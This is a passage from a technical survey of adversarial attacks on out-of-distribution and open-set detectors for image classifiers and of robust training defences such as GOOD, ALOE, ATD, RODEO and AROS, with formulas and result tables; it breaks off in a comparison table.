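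Many of the experiments concern open-set recognition, a form of OOD detection in which the novel inputs belong to categories missing from the training data. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argued that image classifiers recognise a new category mainly by the absence of features they know. A network computes features $h_j(x)$, each of which responds to some pattern in the image, and the logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of them:

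$$z_k(x)=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,h_j(x).$$

An unfamiliar object activates fewer of the features that favour any known class, so the largest logit tends to be low. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer found that images of those six classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, while images of the other four classes activated about six features. In another experiment, they blurred the objects in photographs to find which features responded to them. In the image with the lowest top logit, that logit was 7.53 points below its usual value, and features that normally respond to the object and favour the class accounted for 6.23 of those points.

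This explains why MaxLogit, the largest logit, works as a familiarity score. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) recommended it over the softmax score because softmax discards much of the information about how strongly the features respond. It also suggests how to attack the score. Suppressing familiar features makes a known object look novel, and adding them makes a novel object look known. With a rejection threshold $\theta$, the two attacks have different conditions for success:

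$$\text{missed novelty: } z_k(x+\delta)\ge\theta\ \text{for some }k,\qquad \text{false novelty: } z_k(x+\delta)<\theta\ \text{for every }k.$$

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker would find it "very easy to raise the logit score of at least one class", but wrote only that it might be possible to lower enough logits to cause false alarms.

To make a familiar input look novel, an attacker must get every logit below the threshold, but most are usually below it already. Suppose the threshold is 8 and a familiar image has logits of 10, 7 and 3. The attacker has to lower the first by more than 2 and keep the second from rising by 1. If the logits are 10, 9.5 and 3, the attacker has to lower two of them. The difficulty therefore depends on how many logits are near or above the threshold, and on whether lowering one raises another.

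The argument also applies less well to the softmax score, which an attacker can lower by raising the logit of a rival class. Obadinma and colleagues found that lowering softmax confidence took fewer queries than raising it.

### Testing the prediction

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) tested both attacks on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The classifier, a small convolutional network called VGG32, learned 20 of the classes, and the other 180 served as novel ones. Without an attack, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a completely reversed ranking.

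They considered four objectives. The attacker maximises an objective to cause missed novelty and minimises it to cause false novelty.

| Objective | Formula | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $\max_k z_k$ | Both attacks |
| 2-norm | $\lVert z\rVert_2$ | Both attacks |
| Log-MSP | $\log\max_k \operatorname{softmax}(z)_k$ | Missed novelty |
| Sum-exp | $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | False novelty |

The objectives differ in which logits they push down. For logits of 10, 8 and −2, minimising the max objective lowers only the 10. Minimising the 2-norm lowers the 10 and the 8 in proportion to their size, but also raises the −2 toward zero. Minimising sum-exp lowers all three, with about seven times as much weight on the 10 as on the 8. Enevoldsen and colleagues introduced sum-exp to avoid the 2-norm's problem with negative logits, but the 2-norm was still the strongest objective when the attacker knew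 which images were familiar, giving the lowest AUROC for false novelty.

They call an attacker informed if it applies a false-novelty attack only to familiar images, or a missed-novelty attack only to novel ones. The table shows the AUROC after each attack. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the iterative attack adjusts its step size separately for each pixel value.

| Informed attack | One step | Iterative |
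|---|---|---|
| False novelty | 0.34 (ε = 0.04) | 0.06 (ε = 0.07) |
| Missed novelty | 0.12 (ε = 0.07) | 0.01 (ε = 0.07) |

Missed-novelty attacks did more damage than false-novelty attacks, as Dietterich and Guyer had predicted. One-step attacks pushed the median score of novel images above the 99th percentile of all the original scores, but could not push the median score of familiar images below the 1st percentile. Iteration nearly closed the gap in AUROC, so false novelty seems to need only a more careful search. But the one-step and iterative false-novelty attacks used different budgets, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.07 is about 18 intensity levels out of 255, more than twice the 8/255 that Ledda and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

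Enevoldsen and colleagues tested only one data set and one architecture, and focused mainly on MaxLogit. They caution that other networks and scores may behave differently.

### When the attacker cannot tell familiar from novel

An uninformed attacker applies the same kind of attack to every image. Here, false-novelty attacks lowered AUROC more than missed-novelty attacks of the same size, the reverse of the result for informed attackers. False-novelty attacks disrupted the ranking because they lowered the scores of familiar images more than those of novel ones, while missed-novelty attacks raised both sets of scores together and left their order mostly intact.

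Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to detect novelty by measuring how far a false-novelty attack moved each image's score. This gave an AUROC of 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.83 from MaxLogit itself. The movement depended strongly on the starting score, and when familiar and novel images had the same starting score, their scores moved by similar amounts, so the scores of familiar images probably fell further because they started higher.

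*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the opposite, that perturbation changes the scores of familiar images less than those of novel ones. Its method replaces an image's score with the lowest score found among slightly perturbed versions of it, which is meant to lower the scores of novel images more. The paper recommends adversarially trained networks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Which group has less stable scores probably depends on the network and the scoring function.

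The change in order between informed and uninformed attacks matters less in practice, when the operator has already fixed a threshold. With the same objective and budget, both attackers make the same change to a familiar image they want rejected. The uninformed attacker also changes the novel images, which affects the ranking but not whether the familiar image falls below that threshold.

An invented example shows how far AUROC and the rejection rate can diverge. Three familiar images score 12, 10 and 9, three novel images score 7, 6 and 5, and the system rejects anything below 8.

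| Change to the scores | AUROC | Familiar images rejected | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six lowered by 5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six raised by 5 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Familiar images lowered by 8 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Novel images raised by 8 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Lowering every score by 5 makes the system reject every familiar image but doesn't change AUROC. AUROC can be zero when the system rejects everything or when it accepts everything.

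AUROC can still put a limit on the rejection rate if the share of novel images that the system rejects is also known. Let $F$ be the score of a random familiar image and $N$ the score of a random novel one. Whenever $F$ is at or above the threshold and $N$ is below it, the detector has ranked the pair correctly, so

$$P(F\ge\theta)\cdot P(N<\theta)\le \text{AUROC}.$$

For example, suppose the threshold rejects half of the novel images. After the iterative false-novelty attack, with an AUROC of 0.06, the system must reject at least 88% of the familiar images. After the one-step attack, with an AUROC of 0.34, it must reject at least 32%. The system would have rejected some of these images without an attack, so neither figure is a count of forced abstentions.

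### Large pretrained models

Detectors built on large pretrained models separate familiar from novel images much better than VGG32 does. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) attacked a large vision transformer that had an AUROC of 0.980 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The two data sets contain similar small photographs of different kinds of object, and humans score about 0.96 on this task.

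The detector's novelty score was the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the average features of the nearest known class. This distance accounts for how the features vary together. To make a familiar image look novel, an attacker must move its features away from every class average, whereas hiding a novel image only requires moving its features close to one. MaxLogit has a similar asymmetry, but here a perturbation might move the features away from all the classes at once by pushing them in a direction that no class occupies.

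Fort altered a photograph of a crab so that its novelty score rose from about 1,000, typical of familiar images, to about 2,800, typical of novel ones. The attack followed the sign of the gradient, with a step size of 0.0001 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. This single example shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

Fort's larger tests all measured missed novelty, since the attack changed only the novel images. The next table gives the results for 128 attacked images, with each pixel value changed by at most 1/255.

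| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | Below 0.10 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, ignoring classes. It was much more robust on this task but only slightly more robust when the novel images were house numbers, where its AUROC fell to 0.432 and that of the ordinary distance fell to 0.345. Averaging the scores of two models also helped. With the ordinary distance, AUROC fell to 0.561 and 0.549 for the individual models and to 0.687 for the pair.

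Image resolution made a larger difference. The transformer takes 384-by-384-pixel images, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 originals before attacking them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.413 when the attacker could change the enlarged image, but only to 0.931 when the attacker could change only the original pixels. The enlarged image has 144 times as many values to alter, so a perturbation budget of 1/255 can allow much more damage in some systems than in others.

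CLIP, which compares images with text, was the most fragile. The detector uses one list of words for the familiar classes and another for the novel ones, and its familiarity score is

$$s(x)=\max_i \mathrm{CLIP}(x,\text{familiar word}_i)-\max_j \mathrm{CLIP}(x,\text{novel word}_j).$$

An attacker can lower this score by making the image match a single novel word more closely, without having to reduce its match with every familiar word. The usual reason for expecting false novelty to be harder therefore does not apply to this detector. Fort's CLIP experiment tested only missed novelty, so it does not show whether false novelty is as easy to cause in practice.

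### Attacking both kinds of input at once

Chen, Li and colleagues drew attention to attacks that make familiar inputs look novel in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), when most work on attacking OOD detectors concerned novel inputs. In their example, a detector rejects a stop sign after a small change, so the vehicle doesn't take the correct action.

Their attack on softmax-based detectors starts from a random point within the budget and takes ten gradient steps. For a familiar image, it lowers the cross-entropy between the model's output $F(x')$ and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

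$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F_k(x').$$

For a familiar image, the attack pushes the model's output toward $1/K$ for every class. For a novel image, it lowers the entropy of the output, which makes the model more confident in some class. A separate version attacks the Mahalanobis distance directly.

Chen and colleagues tested four common detectors that had no adversarial training. ODIN adjusts the softmax temperature and adds a small perturbation of its own before scoring an image. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over a collection of unrelated images. The results below are averages over six sets of novel images with a budget of 1/255.

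| Detector | Traffic signs, before → after | CIFAR-10, before → after | CIFAR-100, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.985 → 0.733 | 0.916 → 0.103 | 0.719 → 0.024 |
| ODIN | 0.988 → 0.754 | 0.939 → 0.285 | 0.836 → 0.210 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.983 → 0.705 | 0.885 → 0.325 | 0.709 → 0.179 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.999 → 0.961 | 0.985 → 0.251 | 0.877 → 0.029 |

The traffic-sign detectors performed better at this perturbation size but not at larger ones. At 4/255, AUROC fell below 0.08 for every traffic-sign detector except outlier exposure, which scored 0.669.

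These figures combine false novelty and missed novelty because the attack changed both groups of images. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) note in *HALO* that a combined attack is strictly harder to resist, since it effectively doubles the budget. If the scores of a familiar and a novel image start 3 points apart and the attacker can move each by 2, attacking both images can reverse their order, but attacking only one cannot.

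Chen and colleagues also report the share of novel images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Under attack, this share rose from 4.5% to almost 100% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. This measure can't detect forced abstentions because the threshold is always set to reject 5% of familiar images. However, their plots show the confidence of attacked CIFAR-10 images moving toward zero, so part of the damage came from familiar images looking novel.

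### Dirichlet-based models

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, measured the two attacks separately on Dirichlet-based models. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities. A Dirichlet-based model outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ that describe a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its expected probability for class $k$ is

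$$\bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j .$$

The total $\alpha_0$ is roughly a count of the evidence behind the prediction. Outputs of (18, 1, 1) and (180, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.9, but the second is based on ten times as much evidence. A novel image should produce a low total, even if one class seems more likely than the others.

The attack targets differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. Raising it makes a familiar image look novel, and lowering it makes a novel image look familiar. The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the novel data. The budgets are $\ell_2$ distances, and a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3/255.

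| Model | No attack | Familiar attacked, 0.1 | Familiar attacked, 0.5 | Novel attacked, 0.1 | Novel attacked, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent. They are not comparable with AUROC because their chance level depends on the mix of familiar and novel images. At the largest budget, several scores settle at 15.4, which matches a completely reversed ranking if the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN test images and counted the familiar ones as positives. Under those assumptions, random ranking would score about 28, so a budget of 0.5 took most of the models below chance in both directions.

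Neither attack was consistently stronger. At 0.5, attacking familiar images did more damage to EvNet, while attacking novel images did more damage to DDNet. The advantage that Enevoldsen and colleagues found for attacks that hide novelty may therefore be specific to scores like MaxLogit.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to certify the detectors with randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation within a calculable distance can change that answer. With the least noise, the smoothed PostNet correctly certified 99.3% of the novel images but only 23.6% of the familiar ones. It certified another 74.9% of the familiar images as novel, so it would reject them even without an attacker. PriorNet had the opposite problem, correctly certifying 83.2% of the familiar images but only 3.7% of the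 novel ones. Training PostNet on noisy images gave a better balance, at 63.3% and 93.4% respectively.

### Attacks on the label

An attack that aims only to change the predicted label rarely makes a familiar input look novel. Chen and colleagues ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255 and set each detector to reject 5% of clean familiar images. The four undefended detectors rejected between 4% and 12% of the attacked images, and less than 5% on CIFAR-100.

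Attacks on the label can even make an image look more familiar. Kopetzki and colleagues used differential entropy to tell attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. At an attack budget of 1, all four models scored below 50, the score expected from randomly ranking equal numbers of attacked and clean images. The attacked images tended to have lower uncertainty than the clean ones.

These attacks can still worsen the ranking of familiar images against novel ones. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and attacked its label predictions. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 96.0% to 31.8%, and AUROC for detecting the other classes fell from 0.812 to 0.515. An attack can reduce AUROC this much without pushing many familiar images below the threshold, so the result doesn't conflict with the low rejection rates that Chen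 and colleagues found.

### Current detectors and realistic attackers

Newer detectors are still vulnerable when they are not trained to resist attacks. *RODEO* (2025) reports that its detector, trained without adversarial examples, had an AUROC of 0.830 in an OOD test on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0 under a 1,000-step projected gradient descent attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had studied attacks on OOD detection less than attacks on classification.

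Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) say in *COSTARR* that existing open-set methods detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. Their method also checks for unfamiliar features, using information that the classifier's small weights normally suppress. An attacker might then have to control both kinds of feature, but better detection of ordinary novel images does not guarantee resistance to altered ones.

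*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes a shift from detectors that use only images to ones that combine images and text. Published tests of false novelty against these vision-language detectors appear scarce. Fort's CLIP result suggests they may be fragile, but it concerns missed novelty and an early detector of this type.

The main attacks on familiarity scores described here are white-box attacks on digital images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested their defence against perturbations transferred from other models. A physical attacker could cover part of an object. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that Dietterich and Guyer studied such occlusions, which can make a known object look novel by hiding its familiar features. Covering part of a road sign needs no access to the model, but a person would notice it much more easily than a change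 of 1/255 per pixel.

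## Making out-of-distribution detectors robust

A robust detector must accept familiar images and reject novel ones even after an attacker has altered them. Most defences train the detector on outliers, which are images from an unrelated collection that stand in for the novel inputs it will later receive. The choice of outliers and of which images to perturb during training affects whether a defence mainly prevents false novelty or missed novelty.

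### Where the boundary falls

*RODEO* analyses a simple case. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and novel inputs follow one centred at $a$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector never sees the novel inputs in training. It learns from outliers centred at $a'$, and its best boundary lies halfway to them, at $a'/2$. If everything lies on one line and the attacker can move an input by $\varepsilon$, the error rates are

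$$\text{false novelty: } 1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a'}{2}-\varepsilon\right),\qquad \text{missed novelty: } 1-\Phi\!\left(a-\tfrac{a'}{2}-\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The paper adds the two rates together and proves that, for small $\varepsilon$, the total rises as the outliers move further away than the novel inputs. Calculating the rates separately shows which inputs suffer. Here $a=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$:

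| Distance to training outliers | False novelty | Missed novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 31.5% |

Distant outliers protect familiar inputs but leave novel ones vulnerable, and very close outliers have the opposite effect. In this model, an operator concerned mainly with forced abstention should choose more distant outliers than they would by following the theorem.

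*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar conflict in a two-dimensional example. Perturbing the familiar points during training widened the margin around them. Perturbing only the outliers pulled the boundary closer to the familiar points, which made it slightly harder to disguise an outlier as familiar but easier to get a familiar input flagged as an outlier.

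### Certified protection for novel inputs

Several defences protect only novel inputs. One of them, ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training), searches around each training outlier for the perturbation that makes the classifier most confident, then trains the classifier to be less confident there. ACET offers no guarantee, because the search can miss the worst perturbation.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, replaced the search with a proof. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within the budget and calculates the range that each unit in the next layer can then take. For example, suppose a unit computes $2u-v$, where $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Its largest possible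 value is $2(0.6)-0.2=1.0$ and its smallest is $2(0.4)-0.4=0.4$. Repeating this through the network gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on every logit difference $z_k-z_l$, and hence a limit on confidence:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_k p_k(x+\delta)\ \le\ \max_k\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence cannot exceed $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 0.23. If the rejection threshold is above that, no perturbation within the budget can make the detector accept the image.

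GOOD trains the classifier to keep these limits low around outliers. Applying the full penalty to every outlier causes problems when some resemble familiar images, so the method can apply it only to a chosen share of the outliers, those with the lowest limits. The rest get an ordinary penalty with no perturbation.

The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data. The budget was 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and the attack changed only novel images. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proved limits on confidence instead of the results of an attack.

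| Training method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, 40% of outliers | 89.5% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The true AUROC under the strongest possible attack should lie between the values in the last two columns. For GOOD trained on all outliers, those values are almost equal. For ACET, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745, so ACET may be more robust than GOOD, but nobody has proved it.

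GOOD hardly reduces classification accuracy, but it can make clean detection much worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that their outlier collection still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so the classifier could keep its confidence low on those pictures only by also lowering it on many familiar ones. At a fixed threshold, the system would then reject more of the familiar images even without an attacker. Clean detection suffered much less when familiar and novel images were easier to tell apart. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, GOOD had an AUROC of 0.997 on clean images and a guaranteed 0.981 at a budget of 0.03.

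GOOD's certificates do not cover false novelty. They limit how high confidence can go around a novel image, but forced abstention depends on how low it can go around a familiar one. The same intervals could provide that limit too. For any class $k$,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}p_k(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{u_{lk}}} .$$

GOOD does not train for this bound, so the bound would probably be too loose to certify many familiar images. Training for it might also reduce accuracy more than GOOD's training does. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that used interval bounds to certify labels on familiar images. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, those classifiers had a clean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with about 90% for GOOD. Certifying a familiar image requires a confident prediction throughout the budget, whereas certifying a novel one only requires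 confidence to stay low.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduces *ProoD*, which reduces the loss in clean detection. It combines GOOD's interval bounds with an earlier technique that guarantees confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. The paper reports almost no loss in classification accuracy or clean detection. Like GOOD, however, ProoD certifies only upper limits on confidence around novel inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't make a familiar input look novel.

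Randomized smoothing can certify both kinds of input, although the models that Kopetzki and colleagues smoothed certified one kind much better than the other.

### ALOE trains on both kinds of perturbation

Chen and colleagues designed ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure) to prevent both false and missed novelty. It trains a classifier $F$ on perturbed familiar images and perturbed outliers together:

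$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{familiar}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_k\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which also helps against false novelty. If the correct class keeps a probability of at least 0.8 everywhere within the budget, the maximum softmax probability cannot drop below 0.8. The second term applies outlier exposure to the most damaging version found of each outlier, which trains the classifier to keep its confidence low on perturbed outliers too. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images.

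They also trained two partial versions to measure how much each part contributes. The table gives AUROC before and after an attack on both familiar and novel images. The attack budget is 1/255, and the score is maximum softmax probability.

| Images used in training | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed familiar images only | 0.987 → 0.948 | 0.872 → 0.667 | 0.718 → 0.413 |
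| Perturbed familiar images and clean outliers | 0.999 → 0.984 | 0.978 → 0.784 | 0.846 → 0.538 |
| Perturbed familiar images and perturbed outliers (ALOE) | 0.998 → 0.990 | 0.983 → 0.913 | 0.837 → 0.612 |

On all three data sets, adding clean outliers improved robustness, and perturbing them improved it further. ALOE reduced classification accuracy by less than half a percentage point on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC obscures how many errors it makes at a usable threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of attacked in-distribution images, ALOE also accepted 54% of attacked out-of-distribution images on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100.

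Larger perturbations weakened ALOE. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.833 at a budget of 2/255, 0.735 at 3/255 and 0.755 at 4/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the same model's worst-case AUROC cannot rise with the budget. The measured AUROC rose slightly at 4/255 either because Chen and colleagues retrained the model for each budget or because their ten-step attack missed some of the worst perturbations.

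### Stronger attacks on the early defences

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier tests had made defences look stronger than they were. Some tests used very small perturbations or attacked only novel images. Others attacked the predicted label, even though the defence was meant to protect the detector. For example, open-set adversarial defence, the method by Shao and colleagues, detected novel images with an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the label, but 0.544 when it targeted the detection score.

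They retrained the defences at a budget of 8/255 and attacked the detection score directly with projected gradient descent, perturbing familiar images only, novel images only, and both. The next table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over eight sets of novel images. ATOM trains on the most informative outliers and protects only against novel images being mistaken for familiar ones. ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) is their own method. The other four defences use the maximum softmax probability as their score.

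| Defence | Kind of input protected | No attack | Familiar attacked | Novel attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Familiar | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| Open-set adversarial defence | Familiar | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ATOM | Novel | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| Adversarial training with clean outliers | Mainly familiar | 0.780 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.285 |
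| ALOE | Both | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | Both | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Every earlier defence in the table ranked images worse than chance when the attack changed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. That test is very demanding, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that attacking one kind at a time is more realistic. ALOE stayed above chance when either kind was attacked alone and did worse than chance only under the combined attack.

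Defences need testing against attacks on both novel and familiar images, as ATOM's results show. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATOM and ATD had almost the same AUROC (0.728 and 0.739) when the attacker changed only novel images. When the attacker changed only familiar images, ATOM's AUROC fell to 0.089, while ATD's stayed at 0.734.

Perturbing the outliers in ALOE helped mainly when the attacker changed familiar images, which seems to contradict the two-dimensional example. Under an attack on familiar images, it raised AUROC from 0.544 with clean outliers to 0.664, but under an attack on novel images, only from 0.527 to 0.538. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. ALOE also separated unattacked images better, which probably explains part of this pattern. If clean novel images have lower familiarity scores, an attacker has to lower a familiar image's score further to get it below theirs.

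The change in budget does not explain all of ALOE's decline. At 4/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.373 for ALOE with both kinds of image attacked, while Chen and colleagues had reported 0.755. Two differences could have contributed to this gap. The two groups used different sets of novel images, and the retested model had been trained at a larger budget than 4/255.

### How ATD works

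ATD replaces the classifier's confidence score with a discriminator $D$, a network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. The discriminator receives features from another network, $f$, which has already had a form of adversarial training that gives up less accuracy than the standard one. A generator $G$ produces artificial features from random noise $z$ and tries to make the discriminator mistake them for familiar ones. Training solves

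$$\begin{aligned}\min_G\max_D\ &\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{familiar}}\log\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}D(f(x+\delta))\\&+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\log\Big(1-\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}D(f(x+\delta))\Big)\\&+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big).\end{aligned}$$

The inner minimum finds the perturbation that makes a familiar image look most novel, and the inner maximum finds the one that makes an outlier look most familiar. The discriminator then learns to classify both correctly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a single collection of food photographs as outliers, and the generator supplies a wider range. They did not perturb the generated features, since the generator is already trained to produce features that deceive the discriminator. Perturbing them too reduced robustness.

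Much of ATD's robustness comes from the feature network. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinarily trained one, AUROC with both kinds of image attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. When they kept the robust feature network but trained the discriminator without perturbations, AUROC was still 0.511. With the robust feature network, clean detection was about the same whether or not the discriminator was trained on perturbed images.

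### RODEO and AROS

ATD still depends on a fixed outlier collection for part of its training. *RODEO* instead creates outliers to suit the familiar data, in five steps:

1. Find words close in meaning to the familiar labels, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a familiar image, without erasing it completely.
3. Remove the noise with an image generator, using CLIP to steer the result toward one of the new words.
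4. Discard any result that still looks too much like the familiar class.
5. Adversarially train a classifier on the familiar images and the generated ones, with an extra class for outliers. The probability of the extra class is the novelty score.

This helped most when the familiar images were unlike ordinary photographs. The next table shows AUROC after an attack on both kinds of image, for the same detector trained with different outliers. The attack budget was 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones.

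| Familiar data | Random noise | ImageNet photographs | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.152 | 0.693 | 0.702 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.116 | 0.428 | 0.946 |
| Head CT scans | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.686 |
| Covid-19 chest scans | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.583 |
| Industrial products with defects | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.149 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs worked almost as well as the generated outliers. Industrial defects remained very hard to detect under attack, whichever outliers were used. RODEO also performed somewhat worse than the best undefended detector when there was no attack, with an average AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.901 over 11 data sets. Under attack, RODEO's average fell to 0.635 and the undefended detector's fell to 0.037. These results combine attacks on familiar and novel images, so they do not show how much better RODEO resists false novelty. The boundary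 calculation gives some reason for concern, because outliers close to the familiar data can make false novelty easier to cause.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, proposed AROS, which needs no outlier images. It adversarially trains a classifier on familiar images and fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It then draws artificial outlier features from the low-probability regions of those distributions, and a second network learns to separate them from the real features.

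The second network treats the features as the starting point of a path that follows $dz/dt=h(z)$, where $h$ is a trained function. A point $z^*$ where $h(z^*)=0$ is an equilibrium, and it is stable if nearby paths stay close to it. For example, in one dimension, $h(z)=-2(z-z^*)$ shrinks any displacement from $z^*$ by a factor of $e^{-2}$, to 0.135 of its size, in one unit of time. In more dimensions, nearby paths converge on the equilibrium if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives $\nabla h(z^*)$ has a negative real part. The training loss encourages this by making each diagonal entry negative and larger in size than the sum of the other entries in its row. It also keeps the training features close to equilibria, and a final layer helps keep the equilibria for familiar inputs far from those for novel ones. If this works, a perturbed image ends up near the same equilibrium as the original.

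The stability theorem proves that sufficiently small displacements decay, but it does not certify the detector because it gives no size below which decay is guaranteed. A change of 8/255 to each pixel could move the features too far for the guarantee to hold. The loss also encourages stability only at the training features, and there is no check for each new image.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, AROS had an AUROC of 0.882 without an attack and 0.801 under an 8/255 attack on both kinds of image. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the AUROC under attack fell to 0.176.

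### Comparing the results

Published scores for these methods vary with the novel data, the budget and the kind of image attacked. The table lists results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Scores are directly comparable only between rows with the same letter. The scores for test E come from attacks and are not guarantees.

| Test | Defence | Novel data | Budget | Images attacked | AUROC before | AUROC after |
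|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ALOE | Six data sets | 1/255 | Both | 0.983 | 0.913 |
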